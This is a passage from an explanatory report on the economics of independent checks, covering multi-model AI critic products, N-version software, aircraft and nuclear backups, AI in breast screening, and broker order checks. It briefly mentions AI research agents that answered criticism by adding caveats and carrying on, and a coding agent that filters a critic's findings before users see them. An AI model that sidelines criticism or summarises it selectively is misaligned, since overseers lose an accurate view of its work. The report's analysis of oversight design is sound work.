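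However, AI evaluators do not always favour AI work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 studies that AI agents produced over 12 weeks. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies scored higher than human-written papers for rigour and clarity, but 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Language models that rated the texts also gave the human papers higher scores for novelty and significance.

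This suggests that the result depends on what the critic is asked to judge. A single overall score favours the thorough, well-organised writing that AI systems produce easily, so a resident's half-page about the farmland would score badly. The council could instead ask the critic to identify options that appear in only one plan and to list each plan's faults without ranking the plans. The council could also reserve a place on the short list for at least one plan that a person wrote before seeing the others, which would take councillors a few minutes to read.

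## Products that consult several AI models

Since early 2026, several companies have sold products in which one AI model competes with another or checks its work. The products' prices and default settings give some evidence about which parts of the safeguard can cover their costs.

| Product | Models | What the user receives | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Model Council | Three of the user's choice | A comparison, plus three full answers to open | Part of a $200-a-month plan |
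| Microsoft's Council | OpenAI and Anthropic | Two full reports and a summary | Part of a $30-a-month licence |
| Microsoft's Critique | OpenAI and Anthropic | One corrected report | Part of the same licence |
| GitHub's rubber duck | OpenAI and Anthropic | One piece of work and a summary of the criticism | Paid plans from $10 a month |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Anthropic only | A ranked list of faults | $15 to $25 a review |
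| Google's Deep Think | Google only | One answer | Part of a $200-a-month plan |

### Full answers from rival makers

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026. A user picks three models and asks one question, and each model answers without access to the others' answers. LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) mentions models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the three can come from different makers. A synthesiser then builds a table showing where the answers agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. Users can also open each answer in full, according to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*.

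This feature comes close to the AI part of the safeguard. If one of three flood plans included the farmland, the council could see that in the table and then read the whole plan. But Perplexity sells the feature partly as a way to avoid reading three answers, and some users will read only the table. LeBigData warns that agreement between models can look more reliable than it is, which fits the experiments on correlated errors.

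At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use Model Council, though Mint reported that it might later reach the cheaper Pro plan. Max cost $200 a month when it went on sale in July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That fee covers many other features, so it is weak evidence of what a second and third answer are worth. The computing cost is easier to estimate. If the synthesiser reads each answer for a fifth of the cost of writing one, a question to Model Council costs 3.6 times as much as a question to a single model.

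Under a flat monthly fee, the vendor bears that cost. OpenAI lost money on its $200 plan because subscribers used it more than the company expected, according to Fortune (2025). A vendor in that position has a reason to limit an expensive feature even if customers value it.

Microsoft offers a similar comparison in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports from the web and a company's own documents. In its Council mode, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude each write a full report, and a third model adds a cover letter on where they agree and differ. The user can choose one report or combine them, as Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains. Users have to select Council from a menu. The default is Critique, in which GPT drafts a report, Claude reviews and improves it, and the user receives only the final report.

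### A critic that works behind the scenes

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports a test of Critique on 100 research tasks drawn from real use. Critique scored 7 points higher than a Perplexity product, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Microsoft also gives this improvement as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. Critique's gains over single-model Researcher were largest in breadth and depth of analysis (3.3 points), followed by presentation (3.0) and factual accuracy (2.6).

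These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The reviewing model does extra work, so the systems compared did not have equal budgets, and the post doesn't report the cost or the delay. Microsoft also has the reviewer check for reliable sources, complete coverage and precise citations, which are much the same qualities the benchmark rewards.

The improvement in breadth still matters, because Critique can apparently restore something the first draft left out. If GPT's flood report omitted the farmland, Claude might add it. The council would then get a better report, but it wouldn't know that GPT had missed the farmland, so it would have no reason to be more wary of GPT's next list. Microsoft also wants the reviewer to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". A critic with those instructions will probably improve a plan for river walls rather than write a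 rival plan without them.

GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells programmers an AI critic called rubber duck, named after the habit of explaining a program to a toy duck to notice mistakes. When Claude writes the code, a GPT model criticises it, and in May 2026 GitHub added the reverse pairing (GitHub, 2026). GitHub reasons that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had while writing.

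GitHub tested adding a critic from another model on difficult problems from real software projects. With GPT-5.4 as its critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between itself and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was evidently small, since the critic raised Sonnet's score by only 3.8% even on long problems spanning three or more files. Opus alone still did slightly better than Sonnet with a critic, so a buyer could pay for the stronger model instead. GitHub's results don't include costs, so it's unclear which option is better value.

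Rubber duck has little power over the agent it criticises. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent usually decides when to ask for criticism and tends to skip it for small changes. It also decides how to respond, even when the critic labels a fault as one that must be fixed, and it gives the user a summary of the critique instead of the original text. A programmer can demand a critique at any time, but the main agent still interprets it. This matters because the AI research agents described earlier responded to criticism by adding caveats and carrying on.

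The price is encouraging because, at least for code, criticism from a rival maker's model is already an ordinary feature of a cheap product. GitHub (2026) made rubber duck generally available in June, and GitHub's cheapest paid plan costs $10 a month and includes $15 of usage. Each consultation uses some of that allowance and adds some delay.

### Code review at scale

Programmers usually review changes to a shared program before merging them into the main version. AI has made it harder to keep up with these reviews. Code output per engineer at Anthropic tripled in a year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and reviewers were skimming many changes. The company's Code Review uses several Claude agents to look for different kinds of fault, then checks and ranks their findings. The share of Anthropic's own changes that received substantive comments rose from 16%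 to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average. InfoQ (2026) reported that some developers doubted this delay and the price would suit teams that make many changes. At $20 a review, a team that makes 200 changes a day would pay $4,000 daily. But leaving aside the delay, reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one fault costing $2,000 in every hundred changes. Programmers can find out fairly quickly whether they do, because faulty code tends to crash or fail tests.

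All the agents are Claude models, so they may well miss faults that a Claude model introduced. Anthropic notes that Code Review neither approves nor blocks a change, which leaves the decision to people.

The best usage figures are for GitHub's own review service. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that it accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every change. GitHub also switched to a more capable model, accepting reviews that took 16% longer because positive feedback rose by 6%. This is a small example of a company in a competitive market choosing quality over speed.

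However, GitHub describes pairing models from different makers for rubber duck, but not for this service. In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026), so one company can now supply both the author and the reviewer of a change.

Projects may merge an agent's code without any human review. In a sample of 120 changes that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote and projects merged that summer, 64.2% had received a review from a person, according to Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public work. The median time to merge was 1.24 hours with a human review and 0.2 hours without. Reviewed changes may have been larger or riskier, so the review may not have caused all of the extra time. Projects with more at stake seem to keep people involved more often, since the share with a human review rose to 80.5% in projects that a company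 owned or that had a modest public following.

### Paying for more attempts, or for speed

Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet* describes Deep Think, Google's premium reasoning mode, as generating several ideas at once and considering them together. 9to5Google lists it as part of a plan that costs $199.99 a month. Even at that price, Google limited Ultra subscribers in May 2026 to 10 Deep Think prompts a day, compared with 500 for its main Pro model.

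People therefore do pay for a model to generate alternatives, but a single company's model both generates them and chooses among them. Deep Think is a commercial product similar to repeated sampling, and it also misses options that the model never generates.

OpenAI charges extra for speed in its most expensive personal plan. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and only the $500 plan includes full access to a very fast mode. OpenAI says this mode uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate for two of its models. We can't tell from the list price how many people pay it, but OpenAI evidently expects some customers to value saved minutes very highly. Those customers are unlikely to wait for a product to produce three plans and have a critic review them.

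Some users may imitate a council at almost no cost. A guide from Duke University (2026) describes an AI council as a structured prompt or workflow, with roles such as a skeptic, a citation checker and a final synthesiser. The guide sensibly says that a council can't replace expertise. But if one model plays every role, there are no independent proposers, and an organisation that recorded the result as advice from a council would keep the safeguard in name only.

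### How merging removes alternatives

Suppose again that each of three flood plans overlooks the farmland 30% of the time, independently of the others. A council that reads all three misses the farmland in only 2.7% of cases. If software instead merges the plans and keeps only the options that appear in at least two of them, the farmland is also lost whenever exactly one plan included it, which happens 18.9% of the time. The council then misses it in 21.6% of cases, compared with 30% for a single planner. Merging therefore removes most of the benefit of the extra proposers, although the council still pays for them.

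Model Council avoids this rule by listing points that only one model made, but the farmland appears in its table only if the synthesiser lists it as a separate option. Microsoft's Council is safer because it keeps both reports in full. Critique never produces a second report, and Deep Think gives the user the outcome of the comparison.

None of the five companies in the table describes asking users to write their own answer before they see the AI's. GitHub already uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to improve its reviews, and users would probably rate such a step poorly, since people disliked similar designs in the experiments on AI advice.

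### What buyers seem willing to keep

These products partly support the hopeful view that diversity survives where buyers can see better results. Criticism by a second model has spread furthest in programming, where a missed fault often shows up soon. GitHub even pays to have a competitor's model criticise the work of the one the customer chose. With a flood plan, however, the council may never learn that it should have bought the farmland.

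Microsoft's choices better fit the gloomier view that the market will keep only a merged form that runs without people. Critique is the default, and in August 2026 Microsoft (2026) planned to make it generally available in December. Council was still in early access at that time, according to Microsoft's help page. This difference may reflect cost or technical readiness more than what customers want, since both modes were less than a year old. For now, AI critics look much more secure than rival plans that a person can read, and these products don't include options written by people.

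It is also hard to judge how many people use the rival reports. The Straits Times' *Microsoft abandons personal AI chatbot race With Copilot reboot* reports that Microsoft had over 30 million Copilot subscriptions in September 2026, but that figure counts everyone who could have bought early access, not the people who compare two reports. Both modes are unavailable if a company's administrator blocks Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026). Perplexity recommends Model Council for investment research and complex decisions, but that is not evidence that investors rely on it or that subscribers who tried it in February still use it. GitHub's 60 million reviews are evidence of repeated use, mostly on changes that a programmer can undo.

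Pricing may decide the matter before such evidence arrives. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft revamps Copilot with new tools, support for frontier models* describes an automatic mode in the redesigned Copilot that weighs accuracy, speed and cost and picks one model for a job. Companies pay for the most advanced models according to use, so they would see a charge for each second report they requested but no record in their accounts of an option that nobody proposed.

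## Independent duplication in aircraft, nuclear plants and breast screening

AI products that consult several models are too new to show whether buyers will still pay for a second opinion in ten years. Some older industries have paid for independent duplication for decades. Aircraft makers have had separate teams write software for the same task, the US nuclear regulator has asked plants for backups that work differently from the main system, and many European screening programmes have two specialists read every mammogram. All three fields have faced pressure to save money, time or staff.

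### Writing the same program several times

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter compares their outputs and uses the majority's. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and puts the cost of N independent versions at around N times that of one. Cost was a major obstacle, and most of the interest came from builders of safety-critical systems.

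Supporters hoped to recover some of the cost. If three programs vote, each might need less testing, and engineers could test them against each other instead of working out every correct answer by hand. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. All these savings depended on the versions failing on different inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

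Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. One pair of programs, written at different universities, failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

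One shared mistake was an omission much like the missing farmland. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that also appeared in other people's programs.

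Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a theory that explains why separate teams fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it, then

chance that two versions both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose nine cases in ten are so easy that no program fails, and half of all programs fail on each of the remaining cases. The average failure rate is 5%, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.25% of cases. Instead, both fail on 2.5%, because all their failures are in the same hard tenth of cases.

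A later refinement of the theory is more hopeful. If two groups work so differently that they find different inputs hard, their programs can fail together less often than they would by chance. In the example, if each group found a different tenth of the inputs hard, with no overlap, the programs would never fail together. This is probably the best theoretical argument for human-written options. A resident who is worse than an AI system at planning flood defences overall may still be worth asking if the resident finds different things difficult.

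### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was the leading advocate of N-version programming. He and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were tested.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates, and that the newest UCLA study had not tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

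They also argued that the UCLA method made the versions more alike. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that a voter could compare the programs at several points. The UCLA researchers concluded that programmers should not add their own internal variables, because the voter could not check or correct them. A council could make the same mistake by giving every proposer a detailed template for its flood plan. The plans would be much easier to compare, but if the template had a line for wall height and none for land purchase, the option of buying farmland would probably be missing from all of them.

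Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment, where three versions voting together failed about 17 times less often than one version alone. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Bishop reports a factor of only 4 for the NASA programs, although earlier figures cited by Knight and Leveson imply 30, and about 13 for a later experiment involving the aerospace company Rockwell. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that diversity clearly adds some reliability, but that experts disagree about how much.

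Nobody had settled whether the money spent on N-version programming would have done more good elsewhere. According to Knight and Leveson, only one university experiment had compared it with the alternatives. That experiment found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. People who overlook a case when writing a program may well overlook it again when writing the tests.

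Bishop adds that diversity works best when each version is already good. Suppose, pessimistically, that all faulty versions contain the same fault. If half of all versions are faulty, a vote among three is no safer than a single version. If one in ten is faulty, the vote goes wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single version. If one in a hundred is faulty, the figures are about 0.03% and 1%. Extra proposers therefore prevent a larger share of bad plans as AI planners improve, even though there are fewer bad plans to prevent.

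### Boeing gives up separate programs

Boeing had to decide how much independent duplication to pay for when it designed the 777, its first airliner to rely fully on computers to carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that developing the whole aircraft took more than five years and $5 billion.

The original plan was to write the program for the Boeing 777's primary flight computers in three languages. These were C, Ada and PLM, according to *Boeing 777* (Pilgrim, 2002), a message from an engineer at the company that supplied the computers. Boeing then switched to a single Ada program, which it compiled for three types of processor.

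Yeh (1998), a Boeing engineer, explains why in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, which describes a system with triplicate computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. In a passage quoted on a pilots' forum by Bernd, Yeh notes that university research had found similar errors in independently written programs. Yeh adds that, in Boeing's own experience, most errors came from wrong or misread requirements, and the best remedy was close contact between the programmers and the engineers who wrote the requirements. This contact also let programmers warn the engineers about requirements that would be hard to meet in software. Separate teams would have had to give up that contact to stay independent.

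Boeing had good reason to worry about misunderstandings. Pehrson reports in *Software Development for the Boeing 777* that the aircraft needed 2.5 million lines of new software in 79 systems from suppliers around the world. When Boeing checked the data those systems would exchange for consistency, it found more than 50,000 discrepancies in two months.

Keeping teams apart also takes up the time of whoever answers their questions. Bishop reports that each team in the NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions about the specification, or about 3,000 across 20 teams. A later experiment with a better process averaged 11 per team. Knight and Leveson handled questions by email and sent an answer to every programmer only if it revealed a general flaw in the specification. A council could do the same, so that its proposers could ask what residents want without seeing each other's plans.

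It is harder to tell how far cost and schedule influenced Boeing. Hill (1997), in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*, says that the switch came after long study and that its timing raised costs in the short term. Hill was chief engineer for the 777's embedded software and was defending the decision against press criticism. The switch could still have saved money later, since engineers would make each future change in one program instead of three. Pehrson describes an aggressive flight-test programme and says that a standard language allows tools that would be difficult to use with several languages. Saving time and money may therefore have made the decision easier, but none of these accounts gives it as the reason.

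In terms of the four fates, Boeing kept a cheaper form of diversity for the hardware and dropped diversity for the program. Using three types of processor can expose a flaw in one chip or compiler, but all three will carry out the same mistaken instruction in the program. The equivalent for the council would be to run one AI planner on chips from three manufacturers. Boeing could defend using a single program because people checked it very thoroughly rather than simply trusting it.

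### Airbus keeps two kinds of computer

Airbus made a different choice under similar safety rules. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes two types of flight-control computer on each aircraft, with different functions, software and hardware. One type handles the elaborate functions, while the other runs a simpler and therefore more robust program. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with different software, and it disconnects itself if the two channels disagree significantly.

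No rule clearly required Airbus to do this. According to Traverse and colleagues, a manufacturer has to build in tolerance of design errors only if it wants to do less to prove that its development process avoids them. Airbus built in that tolerance and also did the work to prove that its process avoided design errors.

Two incidents convinced its engineers that the expense was justified. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type shut down in the heat because a batch contained a component that did not meet its temperature specification. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure in one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases the other type of computer was still available. Because these were hardware faults, they are stronger evidence for using different equipment than for using different programs.

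Some of Airbus's duplication also pays for itself. On the A340-600, three computers would be enough to meet the safety target for pitch control, but Airbus fits four so that the plane can take off with one broken. Companies might keep extra AI proposers longer if they were useful in the same way, for example by letting a freight company keep planning when one supplier's service fails.

Independence became harder to maintain as the number of component suppliers fell, because two Airbus design teams choosing parts separately were more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore had the teams agree in advance to use different parts. A city with three AI vendors could similarly ask each to disclose its underlying model and count products built on the same model as one proposer.

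Neither manufacturer can prove from its safety record that it chose correctly. The usual target for catastrophic flight-control failures is one in a billion hours, which a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly. By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet had flown 40 million hours, or 4% of a billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that at such low failure rates, no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently.

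The contrast is mildly encouraging for the safeguard, because Airbus and Boeing compete for the same customers and competition did not force Airbus to copy Boeing's single program. But both companies must meet a strict safety target, and both can spread the cost of software over hundreds of aircraft. A freight company has no regulator checking its routes, and it makes a new plan every time a bridge closes.

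### Nuclear plants: from required backups to calculated risk

A nuclear plant's protection system must shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling when something goes wrong. Plants have long used several identical channels so that one broken sensor or relay cannot disable the whole system. But identical channels do not protect against a fault they all share, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

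The Salem plant in New Jersey had such a failure in February 1983. The automatic system sent a shutdown signal, but neither of the two circuit breakers that should have released the control rods opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The following year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to install additional equipment independent of the main protection system.

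Software made the problem more general, because four channels running the same program also share its mistakes. The NRC's 1993 policy for digital systems required a plant to take each accident in its safety analysis, assume that a common fault had disabled the digital protection system, and show that it could still cope. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. It also needed separate displays and controls so that operators could start the most important safety functions by hand.

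Some reactor designs in other countries went further. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, and Bishop notes that each triggers its own shutdown mechanism, so there is no voting step that could fail. Britain's Sizewell B has a computerised primary protection system and a secondary one without software. Littlewood and colleagues report that the primary system had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after an analysis found that the risk would still be tolerable. A weaker guarantee for one system is easier to accept when a different system backs it up.

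The American nuclear industry argued for years that the 1993 policy was too rigid. A diverse backup costs money to design, license, test and maintain for decades, and it can start when it isn't needed. The policy also required plants to assume the software would fail, however good it was and however rare the accident. Plant owners said the cost and uncertainty discouraged them from replacing ageing analogue equipment with digital systems that might be safer overall.

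In 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a second route, and the commissioners approved it in May 2023. A plant may now use a risk assessment to show how much protection it needs against a common software fault. If the risk is low enough, the plant can rely on other measures and may have no diverse automatic system for a given function. The NRC still generally expects separate manual controls, although an applicant can propose another approach if the design is equally safe. The NRC revised its guidance for reviewers in 2024 to match.

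The reasoning resembles the break-even rule. Suppose a shared software fault would disable the automatic response once in 10,000 demands. If the event requiring that response happens once a year, the plant would face it unprotected once in 10,000 years, and a backup is clearly valuable. If the event is expected only once in 1,000 years, that interval rises to 10 million years, and the money for a backup might do more good elsewhere in the plant.

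This depends on knowing the figure of one in 10,000. That is less of a problem than for aircraft, because about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure would support the figure with 99% confidence. But as Littlewood and colleagues explain, the test cases have to resemble the demands the system will meet in use. A requirement that everyone has misunderstood would probably distort the tests as well as the software.

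American nuclear policy has therefore changed to permit a cheaper form of diversity where an analysis can justify it, but this does not show how many plants will give up a backup. The pressure for the change came mostly from the cost of new equipment and the difficulty of licensing it, not from a plant's fear of losing business to a faster rival.

Nuclear plants also tend to drop protections in the opposite order to the one expected from the freight example, where the company dropped people first and kept the extra machines. A plant can drop the automatic backup but usually keeps the operators and their manual controls, because the operators are already on shift and asking them to press a button adds little cost. This works only if the operators have enough time to react. It also gives them a much smaller task than the safeguard gives people, since they carry out a known response and do not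 have to think of a new one.

### Breast screening: replacing the second reader

A second radiologist finds some of the cancers that the first misses on a mammogram. In much of Europe, two readers therefore examine every screening mammogram, and disagreements go to a third reader or a meeting. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Double reading takes a lot of skilled labour for each extra cancer it finds, because screening finds cancer in only about five or six women per thousand. Many countries also have too few radiologists.

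American clinics tried using software as a second reader long before the current AI systems. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided detection in the early 2000s, and most clinics adopted programs that marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such software. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way, so clinics had kept a second check, and insurers had paid for it, without finding more cancer.

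The newer systems do much better. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Hernström and colleagues reported the detection figures in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

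| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers. The last row shows the trial's main test, which compared how many cancers appeared between two screening rounds. These include cancers that the first round missed, so a method that misses more cancers would produce more of them. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not substantially worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

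Other studies found similar results. In the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. The hospital then replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI system. In the Copenhagen region, Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) found that the reading workload fell by about a third after the screening programme began using AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reader. Detection also rose, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In February 2025 the British government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women.

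Of the three histories, breast screening is the clearest case of a cheaper form of duplication that keeps the protection. In the MASAI design, one radiologist still reads every image, and a second reads those with the highest risk. Health services may eventually cut further. In the hospital's results, AI alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250, which gives health services an obvious reason to ask whether every image still needs a radiologist.

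The remaining reader may also be less independent. In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's risk score and its marks on the image. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly.

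PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, shows how software can let the person judge first. Radiologists chose whether to use an AI system. One of its functions alerted them to look again at an examination only after they had judged it normal, and only if the AI rated it highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) report that these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A freight company's software could likewise interrupt a dispatcher only when the AI's route differs from the dispatcher's in a way that matters.

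MASAI also depended on records of missed cases, and the council has no such records for flood plans it never saw. A woman whose cancer the readers missed often develops symptoms within two years, and a cancer registry can link the diagnosis to her earlier mammogram. This let researchers check that halving the human work had not let more cancers through.

### The goal that everyone shares

Everyone agrees that an aircraft should respond to its controls, a reactor should shut down when needed, and a radiologist should find the cancer, so an independent check can compare answers with that standard. The flood council has no such standard, because residents may disagree about whether to protect the most houses, the poorest district or the riverside park.

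Even in software, diversity does little to protect against mistaken requirements. In one project that Bishop describes, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. All the faults that appeared when the teams compared their programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. The teams sometimes exposed these by reading the same sentence differently, but if a requirement had been clear and wrong, all three would have followed it. Bishop therefore suggests that, where possible, protective systems should do different things. In the flood case, this would mean asking one proposer for ways to keep the water out, another for ways to reduce the damage when it gets in, and a third for ways to help people move away from the river.

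A council also needs to read the plan that disagrees with the others, so it shouldn't use a vote to choose among such proposals. Voting works on an aircraft because, in most cases, two computers that agree can safely overrule the third.

In breast screening, a shared goal can hide a disagreement about values. Screening finds some cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. A programme that detects 29% more cancers may save lives, treat more women unnecessarily, or do both. Even if two radiologists, or a radiologist and an AI system, agree that an image shows a cancer, their agreement does not settle whether a healthy woman would want them to look for it.

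## Trading and military planning, where speed matters most

Delay does more harm in trading and military planning than in a screening clinic, which loses very little if the second radiologist reads a mammogram the next morning. A stock trader can lose a trade if an order arrives a fraction of a millisecond late, and the enemy may move while a military staff is still comparing plans. Both fields still have safeguards, so delay alone is not enough to eliminate them. US regulators made stockbrokers keep an automatic check on every order, and the US Army still expects its staffs to prepare several plans, although a commander can cut the number to one.

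### Why brokers stopped checking orders

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. The broker is legally responsible for every order that reaches the exchange under its name. So customers' orders used to pass through the broker's computers, which could reject any that were suspiciously large or that the customer could not pay for.

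In the 2000s, some brokers began letting fast customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name. Traders called this naked access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later cited an estimate that naked access made up 38% of average daily trading volume in US stocks.

The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) explains why customers wanted to avoid the checks. A firm offering to sell shares risks a loss if their value rises before it can withdraw the offer. Suppose it is offering shares at $20.00 when news raises their value to $20.05. The first buyer to arrive gains five cents a share, while a buyer who is even slightly later gains nothing, so the loss from a delay is not proportional to its length.

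Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access* reports that typical checks took about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second). According to the Chicago Fed, each 100 miles between a trader's computer and the exchange adds about a millisecond, so a check added about as much delay as moving the computer 12.5 miles further away. Exchanges were already selling space for traders' computers next to their own, and customers who bought it were unlikely to accept such a delay willingly.

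The checks caused only a small part of the delay on the ordinary route. WatersTechnology's *Aite* estimates that a typical connection through a broker takes 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the checks' 125 microseconds are about 2% to 3% of that. A broker could have kept the checks and still given customers nearly all of the extra speed, but a customer racing against someone with naked access would have lost by 125 microseconds.

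Some firms also removed their own protections. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits from some of its terminals to speed up trading, and in February 2008 a rogue trader lost $141.5 million using one of them. The Chicago Fed also mentions a trading firm where, in 2003, an employee who didn't work on trading algorithms switched one on. The firm became insolvent in 16 seconds and took 47 minutes to notice.

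### What the market access rule requires

All five SEC commissioners voted on 3 November 2010 to end naked access, WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reports. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which sets out the new rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send $720 million of orders.

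The rule, known as 15c3-5 or the market access rule, requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. The broker's systems must reject any order that would exceed these limits, looks like a duplicate, or has an implausible price or size. The limits apply to orders as they go out, because a broker that waited for completed trades could discover a breach too late. The broker must control the checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's checks are adequate, although it may share some of the work with a customer that is also a registered broker. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

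Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received about the proposal supported its aim, but many objected to the details. Some firms said the rule covered ordinary brokerage that posed little risk, and others warned that the delay would reduce trading and drive small firms out of the market. In Flanagan (2011), *Market Access Rule Debated*, the head of an AI-based investment firm predicts a two-tier market in which brokers trade faster than their customers.

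Firms also disputed the cost. The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would pay a total of $114.4 million to set up the checks and $112.9 million a year to run them, or about $82,000 a year each. One broker put the cost of the technology alone at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and another at more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and most brokers already had much of what they needed. It accepted that the rule might push some small brokers to merge and could raise trading costs, but decided that the protection justified this.

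About a quarter of the yearly cost the SEC estimates for each broker is for five hours of the chief executive's time. Human attention is expensive here too, but the chief executive spends those hours once a year and never delays an order.

The fear that the rule would reduce trading seems to have been mostly wrong. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened after the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks added delay, and some strategies that depended on speed disappeared. But firms that offered to buy and sell shares had more time to update their prices after news arrived, so faster traders took advantage of outdated prices less often. These firms passed the whole benefit on to other traders through lower trading costs. The market worked better despite the delay, which suggests that much of the speed had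 only helped some traders at the expense of others.

### Knight Capital

Nine months after the last part of the rule took effect, Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, still lacked adequate checks. On 1 August 2012, obsolete code in one of its systems began sending unintended orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that the system sent over four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight lost more than $460 million, about four times what the SEC expected all 1,375 brokers together to spend on the checks in a year.

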